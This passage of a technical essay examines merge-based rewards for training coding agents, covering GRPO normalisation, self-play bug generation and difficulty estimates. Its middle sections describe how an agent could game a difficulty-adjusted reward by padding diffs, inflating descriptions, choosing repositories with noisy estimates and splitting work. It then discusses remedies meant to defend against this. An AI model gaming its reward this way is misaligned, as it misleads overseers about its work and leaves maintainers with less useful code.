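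Correcting for task difficulty also leaves the bias toward narrow fixes in place. In the earlier example of a slow page, reviewers merged the partial fix 65 percent of the time and the full fix 55 percent. Both fixes are attempts at the same task, so they share a baseline, and subtracting it leaves the 10-point difference unchanged.

GRPO also works poorly with real merges. A maintainer who receives eight pull requests for one bug will merge at most one, so an easy bug and a hard bug could both have a measured success rate of one in eight. A company would have to either score the attempts with tests or a simulated maintainer, or submit one attempt and estimate the success rate p from earlier pull requests for similar tasks.

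### The dispute over the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation is small when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, so dividing by it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They call this a "question-level difficulty bias" and propose Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which omits the division.

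Other researchers make a seemingly opposite complaint. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) finds that questions the model gets right about half the time dominate GRPO's updates. *MCPO* (2026) argues that questions a model mostly gets right receive too little weight for the model to consolidate what it has learned.

Both complaints are correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with rewards of 1 or 0, each update has a direction, from the failed attempts toward the successful ones, and a multiplier that depends on how evenly the group splits. For large groups the multiplier is √(p(1 − p)) with the division and p(1 − p) without it, where p is now the model's own success rate on the task:

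| Success rate | Multiplier without division | Multiplier with division |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 55% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a task with a 5 percent success rate gets 19 percent of the weight of one with a 55 percent success rate. With the division, it gets 44 percent. GRPO thus gives very easy and very hard tasks more relative weight than Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, but they still count for less than tasks in the middle. *WEAVE* (2026), which trains coding agents with GRPO, says that normalising within the group makes easy and hard tasks contribute comparably. This is an overstatement, at least where the reward is either 1 or 0.

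Bay and Yearick applied the formulas to 215,608 maths problems with known success rates for one model. Problems that the model solved less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the time received 13.9 percent of the total weight without the division and 24.7 percent with it. The difference shrinks with small groups, to 14.3 versus 17.0 percent in a simulation with eight attempts per problem.

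Groups in which every attempt gets the same result are a bigger obstacle, because the model can't learn from them without a difference between attempts. With eight attempts per group, this happens in 25 percent of groups when the success rate is 84 percent, 1 percent when it is 55 percent, and 66 percent when it is 5 percent. Across the maths problems, it would happen in 44 percent of groups. The DAPO method replaces these groups with newly sampled ones.

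*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that group-relative training undervalues successes on hard tasks, because it uses only groups with at least one success and one failure. If a task's true success rate is 5 percent, the groups of eight attempts that meet this condition have an average success rate of about 15 percent, so a success seems less exceptional than it is. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this.

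### What happened when researchers changed the weights

Liu and colleagues' experiments don't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. Dr. GRPO's clearest benefit was that wrong answers became much shorter. For a coding agent, dividing by length may matter more than dividing by the standard deviation. It reinforces each step of a short successful run more strongly than each step of a long one, so it would favour brief work even if the merge reward were fair.

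In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested division by the standard deviation separately and argue that it gives each question a suitable step size, with larger steps where the model's success rate changes smoothly. Partway through training a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the training questions was higher with division, by about 3 percentage points on an easy set and 7 on a hard set, but the gap then narrowed. In a model with 7 billion parameters that could already solve most of its training questions, the final difference between the methods was within the normal variation between runs.

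Larger projects found little difference. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation, and not dividing at all, and all three performed similarly. *Magistral* (2025) reports no significant difference among roughly the same three options.

Giving hard questions more weight on purpose had a clearer effect in one study. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, replaced the standard deviation with the mean absolute deviation, which gives every question the same total weight as long as the group contains both successes and failures. They then increased the weight of questions with lower success rates. These are the average scores of a 7-billion-parameter model on six maths benchmarks:

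| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 22.04 |
| Dr. GRPO | 37.40 |
| GRPO | 37.61 |
| DAPO | 37.94 |
| Extra weight on harder questions | 39.79 |

Dropping the standard deviation (along with Dr. GRPO's other change) changed the score by 0.2 points, while favouring harder questions raised it by 2.2. Both effects are small compared with the 15 points or more that every method gained over the untrained model. All of these results except those of *The Art of Scaling* and *Magistral*, which cover more than one kind of training, come from maths problems with answers a program can check, so they provide little evidence of how large the effects would be for merges.

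Dividing by the standard deviation also causes a more practical problem for coding agents. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that when every attempt in a group is equally correct, the division greatly inflates small differences in behaviour. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy bug work, but four earn 1.00 and four earn 0.99 because their diffs are slightly longer. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the attempts count as +1 and −1, just as if half had succeeded and half had failed. A developer who added a tiny bonus for short diffs would therefore be training the agent strongly to shorten its diffs, mostly on tasks it had already mastered. Cursor uses neither of the two divisions that Liu and colleagues criticise.

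### Models that set their own tasks

Some researchers change which tasks a model trains on instead of how much each one counts. Yang and colleagues set aside problems that their model never solved in 16 attempts and brought them back once the model had improved. Cursor increases the share of hard tasks in the later stages of training.

Self-play goes further and has a model create the tasks. In Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, one model plays two roles, putting bugs into real repositories and repairing them. The repairer earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the bug-maker's reward is:

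- −1 if the bug fails basic checks, such as breaking at least some tests
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8 × s in all other cases

If the repairer gets eight attempts at a bug, the bug-maker earns 0.78 when one succeeds, earns 0.10 when four succeed and loses 0.58 when seven succeed. Since a very hard bug might by chance never get fixed, the bug-maker does best by aiming for a repair success rate of around 20 percent. Wei and colleagues adapted this rule from Absolute Zero, a 2025 system in which a single model proposes coding tasks and learns by solving them.

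The full system improved the model by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. But the results were nearly as good when Wei and colleagues dropped the reward for intermediate difficulty and rewarded the bug-maker only for producing valid bugs. They suspect that the bug-maker can't learn what made a bug hard from a single noisy success rate. The bug-maker's instructions seem to have mattered more. When asked simply to introduce bugs, it made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The repairer learned more when the instructions were to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes.

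A success rate of zero also doesn't show whether a task is impossible or just too hard for the model. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a model four attempts at each of 63 generated bugs. It failed every attempt on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on 3, so for 79.4 percent of the bugs, GRPO had no difference between attempts to learn from. A stronger teacher model solved 17 of the 47 at least once. The other 30 may be impossible or just too hard for both models.

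Liang and colleagues reward their bug-maker when a bug is useful for training. A bug counts as useful if the student always fails to fix it and the teacher succeeds at least half the time, in which case the student first imitates the teacher's repairs. It also counts if the student sometimes succeeds but less often than the teacher. After two further rounds of training, the student solved 31.7 percent of SWE-bench Pro, up from 27.7 percent originally. A comparison system with the same teacher but the older bug-maker reward reached 29.9 percent. Part of the 1.8-point advantage may come from selecting the student's tasks more carefully, since the two systems also differed in that.

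These rewards are for choosing practice material. Repairing an artificial bug doesn't help the project, however much a model learns from it. If an agent chose real issues by the same rule, it would look for tasks it fails about 80 percent of the time, and reviewers would have to deal with the failed attempts. A company can reasonably train its agent on difficult tasks in a sandbox and have it choose useful tasks in real repositories, but it needs a different reward for each.

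### Where could p come from?

The most direct way to estimate the expected merge rate for a task is to use similar past pull requests in the same repository, which also corrects for how lenient its maintainers are. But there are usually few of them. Even with 20 earlier performance fixes and a true merge rate of 55 percent, the estimate would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Pooling repositories gives more data, but differences between them then affect the estimate again.

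Other models' success rates are easier to collect, because any number of models can attempt the same task in a sandbox. These rates can also help separate a hard task from one that may be impossible, as the teacher in SWE-growth shows. But they usually measure whether tests pass, and a maintainer may still reject working code. Difficulty also depends on the model, so a task that a weaker model solves 5 percent of the time might be routine for the agent in training.

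Item response theory, which test designers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a question, offers a way to adjust for this. In its simplest form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

where a is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty. With the results of many agents on many tasks, a developer can estimate both. If the average agent has an ability of 0, documentation has a difficulty of −1.66 and the performance fix −0.20. An agent with an ability of 1 would then succeed 93 percent of the time on documentation and 77 percent on the fix.

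That example also shows why p needs regular updates. If the developer kept using 0.84 and 0.55 after the agent had improved by that much, the average reward after subtracting p would be 0.09 for documentation and 0.22 for the fix. The agent would start to favour performance work only because the estimates were old. The formula also assumes that each agent has a single ability, but an agent that writes excellent documentation may be very bad at fixing bugs that depend on timing.

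The size of a reference patch, the solution a person wrote, is easy to measure. In CursorBench, Cursor's internal test, the median reference patch changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version. Cursor takes this as a sign that its tasks are closer to real work. But its task descriptions are also much shorter, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the other two, so part of the difficulty is working out what the user wants. Diff size only weakly separated merged from unmerged pull requests in AIDev, so it would be a poor guide to p by itself. An open issue has no reference patch yet, so the measure suits training on past work better than rewarding live work.

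Cursor uses simple measures of the agent's effort, such as how many turns it took and how much it reasoned, to pick harder tasks for later training. Human completion time is a similar measure, but people and agents struggle with different things. A person might take all afternoon to update 200 files by hand, while an agent would do it quickly and rarely make a mistake. A developer would have to check either measure against real merge rates before converting it into p.

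### What is a merge worth?

Human completion time approximates the labour that the agent saves. But if the reward is weighted by it, and the agent's time rises in proportion to a person's, the agent still earns more per hour on tasks with higher merge rates. In the two-task example, suppose a person would also need 5 minutes for the documentation change and 60 for the performance fix. The fix then earns 33 points per attempt and the documentation change 4.2. However, the agent can attempt twelve documentation changes in an hour, earning 50.4 points. The hourly rewards for documentation and the fix therefore have the same ratio as their merge rates, 0.84 to 0.55.

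Market prices are better evidence of value because someone has agreed to pay them. *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, contains more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, with total payouts of $1 million. The programming jobs range from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features, and a model's score can be given as the money it would have earned. Although SWE-Lancer is a benchmark, a developer could use the same prices as value weights in a training reward.

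An agent with an 84 percent chance on a $50 fix and a 5 percent chance on the $32,000 feature would then earn an average of $42 per attempt at the fix and $1,600 per attempt at the feature. This removes the preference for easy work, but one merged feature counts as much as 640 small fixes, so a single lucky success could dominate a round of training. Capping the prices would make training steadier but would undervalue the largest jobs.

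A price also mixes value with difficulty, because clients have to offer more when few freelancers can do the job. Repairing a broken payment button might cost only $50, because many freelancers can do it, yet save a shop thousands of dollars a day. Much open-source work has no price, so maintainers would have to judge its value themselves, for example by giving each issue a priority before any agent starts on it.

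## How could the correction be gamed, and what else would help?

A difficulty-adjusted reward is larger for merges on tasks that look hard, so an agent can get more reward by making an easy task look hard or by finding easy tasks that already do. No published study has shown a coding agent doing either, so the examples below are inferred only from the incentives, and their numbers are invented.

### When easy work looks hard

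An agent can game the correction by padding its diff if the developer estimates the chance of a merge from that diff. Padding raises the agent's reward whenever it lowers the estimate by more than it lowers the real chance of a merge. The formula from the splitting example, 0.9 × exp(−lines / 1000), gives the 17-line fix for the web shop's delivery dates an estimate of 0.88. If the agent adds 500 lines of sample dates that no test needs, the estimate drops to 0.54. That may be right for a typical 517-line change, but most changes of that size do far more than this one. Maintainers who skim the sample dates might still merge the padded fix 80 percent of the time. After the developer subtracts the estimate from the reward, the short version earns 0 on average and the padded one earns 0.26.

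If a language model rates difficulty from the pull request's description, the agent could raise the rating without adding lines, by describing the same 17 lines as a repair of time-zone handling across the whole shop.

Estimates can also be wrong by chance, even if the agent does nothing to influence them. Suppose the agent can choose among performance fixes in ten repositories, and each repository would merge its work 55 percent of the time. The developer estimates each repository's rate from 20 earlier pull requests, with the same 11-point standard error as before. The lowest of the ten estimates will be around 38 percent on average. An agent that learns to work in that repository earns about 0.17 per attempt without doing anything better, which is more than half of the 0.29 advantage that documentation had under the plain merge reward. The agent doesn't need to see the estimates, because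 training reinforces whatever earned more. The developer can weaken this effect by pulling each estimate toward the average of all ten.

Broad categories cause a similar problem. Suppose half of all performance fixes just replace a slow library call and get merged 80 percent of the time, while the other half are redesigns that get merged 30 percent of the time. The category's average is 55 percent, so an easy fix earns 0.25 on average and a redesign loses 0.25. The agent learns to do only the easy fixes, and checking how much performance work it does won't reveal the change. Narrower categories would help, but dividing 20 earlier fixes among four categories leaves five in each, which doubles the standard error of the average to 22 points.

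### Fixing the estimate before the agent acts

A little algebra shows what a safe estimate needs. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of a merge if the agent takes action 1 or action 2, and let b₁ and b₂ be the estimates that the developer subtracts in each case. The average advantage of action 1 is

(p₁ − p₂) − (b₁ − b₂)

The agent can use a difference between b₁ and b₂ to increase its reward without getting more changes merged. In the padding example, p₁ − p₂ is 0.80 − 0.88 = −0.08, so padding makes a merge less likely. But b₁ − b₂ is 0.54 − 0.88 = −0.34, and subtracting it turns the loss into a gain of 0.26.

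This extra gain disappears only if the estimate, like any baseline, stays the same whatever the agent does. The developer therefore has to set the difficulty estimate before the agent acts, using data that the agent can't influence. The developer can use an issue written by a user, the repository's earlier record and other models' attempts in a sandbox, but not the agent's diff, its description or the time it spent. An issue that the agent wrote itself is also ruled out, even if the agent wrote it weeks before opening the pull request. The same rule applies if the developer divides the reward by the estimate, since a fixed estimate then only rescales the rewards for a task.

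An early estimate misses what the work reveals. Fixing a wrong date may turn out to involve four modules, and the agent gets no allowance for the extra work. On assigned tasks, such errors add noise but don't favour one way of doing the work over another, as long as the developer scores an abandoned task as a failure.

The rule prevents padding, but it does not prevent the problems with noisy estimates and broad categories, because an agent that picks its own task also picks that task's estimate.

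### Insurers and their patients' diagnoses

American health insurers have been paid under a difficulty-adjusted reward for two decades. Medicare, the government's insurance for older people, pays private insurers a fixed amount for each person who joins one of their Medicare Advantage plans. The amount is a base rate multiplied by a risk score, which rises with the number and severity of the person's recorded illnesses. Without this adjustment, insurers would profit from attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones, but the score depends on diagnoses that the insurers themselves submit.

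The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton estimated in a working paper that insurers' risk scores were inflated by 6 to 16 percent, according to UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion* (2015). Scores were highest at the insurers most closely integrated with doctors, such as physician-owned ones. That fits the rule about data, because these insurers presumably have the most influence over what doctors record.

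MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that plan members' risk scores will still be about 10 percent higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. Medicare cuts all the plans' scores by 5.9 percent to compensate, which leaves them about 4 percent too high, at a cost of $22 billion. The flat cut is also unfair. In 2024, 16 percent of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, while eight insurers averaged more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare. A developer who discounted every agent's claimed difficulty by the same amount would likewise penalise accurate agents and still over-reward those that exaggerate most.

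The size of the inflation is disputed. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo from an industry group that supports Medicare Advantage, cites an estimate of only 1.5 to 2 percent by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare. Not all of the inflation is gaming, either. MedPAC notes that some plans document illnesses more completely than traditional Medicare's doctors do, just as an agent's longer description might be more accurate.

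Insurers can also gain from people whose scores are too high to begin with, much like the agent that settles in the repository with the lowest estimate. In *How does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues found that after Medicare began adjusting payments for illness in 2004, insurers selected less on the characteristics in the formula and more on those it left out. Overpayments rose, reaching an estimated $30 billion in 2006, or nearly 8 percent of all Medicare spending. This was partly because costs vary more among people with high predicted costs, so insurers can more easily find members who cost far less than the formula predicts. Surgeons similarly chose healthier patients even though their report cards adjusted for illness.

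MedPAC projects that this kind of selection will cost $57 billion in 2026, more than twice as much as the extra diagnoses. Some of it happens without any scheme by insurers, because people who use little care for reasons unrelated to health may prefer these plans. If coding agents follow a similar pattern, preventing padding could still leave selection, the larger problem, in place.

Geruso recommends giving less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate. MedPAC wants the formula to ignore diagnoses that come only from health risk assessments, and to use two years of records instead of one. MedPAC credits a new formula, phased in from 2024 to 2026, with reducing the inflation by 2.9 percentage points a year. So choosing data carefully can help a good deal even when the party being paid still supplies it.

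### Which choice does each remedy limit?

Instead of refining the difficulty estimate, a developer could limit the agent's choices or reward something other than single merges. The remedies differ in which of the agent's three choices they affect:

| Remedy | Which task | How much to change | Where to submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign tasks | Removes the choice | No effect | Removes the choice |
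| Reward completed issues | No effect | Discourages splitting and stopping early | No effect |
| Group linked pull requests | No effect | Discourages splitting | No effect |
| Score later outcomes | May favour easy tasks | Discourages fixes that soon break | Makes lenient repositories less attractive |
| Have experts review a sample | Depends on what they are asked | Discourages narrow or padded work | Applies one standard everywhere |
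| Track the mix of work | Reveals a shift | Reveals a shift | Reveals a shift |

Assigning tasks to the agent is the most direct protection against task selection. It also keeps the agent from exploiting noisy estimates and broad categories by seeking out the tasks they over-reward. But someone has to sort the issues. Drawing issues at random from the backlog avoids that work but gives the agent trivial and hopeless issues as often as important ones. A reasonable compromise is to have maintainers give each issue a priority and draw the important ones more often.

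Assigning tasks to the agent doesn't stop it from making a small fix, such as adding the one-day rule for Australian addresses instead of repairing the shop's time zones. Users can also start to assign easier work. If an agent does small jobs well and large ones badly, people will give it small jobs, and it will get little practice at large ones. The developer can correct for this by choosing which assigned tasks to train on.

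### Paying for finished work

Rewarding each completed issue removes most of the gain from splitting. Data from companies suggest that counting issues instead of pull requests would substantially change what is rewarded. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare changes in output at firms that adopted AI tools earlier with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers added 30 percent more lines of code and opened 23 percent more pull requests. The number of resolved issues did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent.

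If the 23 percent figure is accurate, the firms opened at least 10 percent more pull requests for each issue they resolved (1.23 / 1.12 = 1.10). A reward for each pull request would have counted that increase as extra success. The firms could still have made more progress than the issue count showed if the issues had become larger, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time didn't change. They attribute the shortfall in resolved issues to code review, which took longer and led to more comments and revisions. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone was gaming a count.

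*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Adopting AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, cumulatively increased commits by 180 percent but projects by only 50 percent. Code activity seems to be a poor guide to finished work even when no reward depends on that activity.

Counting closed issues can also be gamed. The one-day rule would close the delivery-date issue just as the full repair would. An agent that can open issues could also split the work by filing separate issues for the checkout, the invoices and the emails. Only issues that someone else wrote should count, and someone other than the agent should decide when they are complete.

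The signal would also be sparse. Few conversations in the OpenHands data led to a known pull request outcome, and fewer still would lead to a completed issue. A repair that takes four pull requests yields one reward, after the last one, and the training algorithm has to assign credit for it among the steps in all four.

A less demanding version is to group linked pull requests. The developer treats all the pull requests for one job as a single attempt and rewards it once, when the whole job is merged. This works even if nobody has filed an issue for the job, but the developer needs a way to tell which pull requests belong together. If the developer relies on links that the agent adds, the agent gets more reward by leaving them out.

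Automatic grouping makes many mistakes, as a study of repairs to merged code shows. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) first looked for later bug fixes that reached the same repository within 30 days of the merge and edited at least one of the same files, ignoring boilerplate. This flagged 22.9 percent of agents' merged pull requests. A language model, checked against human judgments, then compared each pair and found that only 4.5 percent had been followed by a fix for something they had introduced. A developer who grouped pull requests by such simple rules would often combine two unrelated jobs into one reward, and the agent might learn to avoid working on the same file twice. A second check by a language model reduces these errors but costs money for every pair.

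### Waiting to see whether the change holds up

Follow-up fixes could also serve as a training signal. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merged pull requests from agents and people over the same period, in projects with at least 500 stars. Fixes followed 3.68 percent of the agents' merges and 2.34 percent of the people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The data end in July 2025, so current agents may do better or worse.

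For 69.6 percent of the fixes to agents' merged changes, the agent that made the change also opened the fix. A plain merge reward would therefore often reward an agent twice for a faulty change and its repair, but only once for a correct change. Grouping each fix with the change it repairs removes the extra reward, and deducting some reward for the fix gives the agent a reason to get the change right the first time.

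However, the deduction would have little influence. At a fix rate of 4.5 percent, subtracting 1 for each merge that needs fixing lowers the average reward by only 0.045 per merge. A larger deduction could make the agent more cautious about difficult work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, among pull requests in the same repository that changed the same number of files, those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Many commits probably mean the work was hard to get right, so punishing later fixes without allowing for difficulty would bring back the bias toward easy tasks.

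Waiting also has drawbacks. About half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, so a one-week wait misses the other half. At Cursor's fastest pace of one update every five hours, the model would have gone through more than 30 updates by the end of that week, and the feedback would apply to an old version. Even a 30-day check would miss problems that take longer to appear, such as a wrong date in a calendar added next year. It would also tend to miss pointless code, because code that nobody uses rarely needs fixing.

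### Asking an expert

Experienced developers can judge a change much sooner, and they notice problems that tests miss. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tested this twice. For its *Research Update*, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged that none could be merged as is. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, compared with 1.3 hours for a person to do a typical task from scratch.

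In METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by agents from 2024 and 2025, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so the result probably understates what they could achieve in normal use.

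Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions. This seemed rare in METR's sample, where only 1 of 27 issues had a change that failed the tests but that maintainers accepted.

Experts disagree with one another, though. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent. Missing automated checks and changing standards may explain some of those refusals. When METR asked them how close each change was to being mergeable, their average answer was about 90 percent, so a graded score may be a better training signal than a yes or no.

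Reviewing everything would take far too much expert time, and even reviewing a sample takes a lot. With an acceptance rate near 68 percent, a developer would need about 700 yes-or-no reviews of each version of an agent to detect a 5-point drop with reasonable confidence. At 20 minutes per review (an invented figure), that is over 230 hours of expert time per version. Expert review is therefore more practical as an occasional check on a less time-consuming reward than as the reward itself.

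The developer should draw the sample at random after the agent has submitted its work, so that the agent can't save its best effort for the changes that will be reviewed. Reviewers also need to see the other issues the agent could have chosen, so that they can judge its choice of task. If they judged only whether a change could be merged, they would approve a well-written correction to the documentation even if the agent had ignored a broken payment button to write it.

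### Watching the mix of work

A developer can also look directly for the bias during training. Cursor monitored Composer's editing rate and found that it was avoiding risky edits. For a merge reward, the useful figures would include the share of each type of task, the typical diff size, the number of pull requests per issue and the share of work sent to each repository.

Figures from live use can mislead, because users' requests may change at the same time as the agent. A cleaner method is to give every version of the agent the same backlogs and record which tasks it picks, then give it the same assigned tasks and record how large its changes are. If two versions each make 200 choices and the share of documentation tasks rises from 50 to 60 percent, the rise is about twice its standard error and worth investigating. These tests can run in a sandbox, so they take computing time but no reviewers'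 time.

The figures can't show whether a shift is bad. Smaller diffs might mean that the agent has stopped rewriting code nobody asked it to touch, so someone still has to read a sample of the work. The developer should also avoid turning the figures into a reward, such as a bonus for keeping performance fixes at 20 percent of the total, because the agent could meet that quota by replacing slow library calls and never attempting a redesign.
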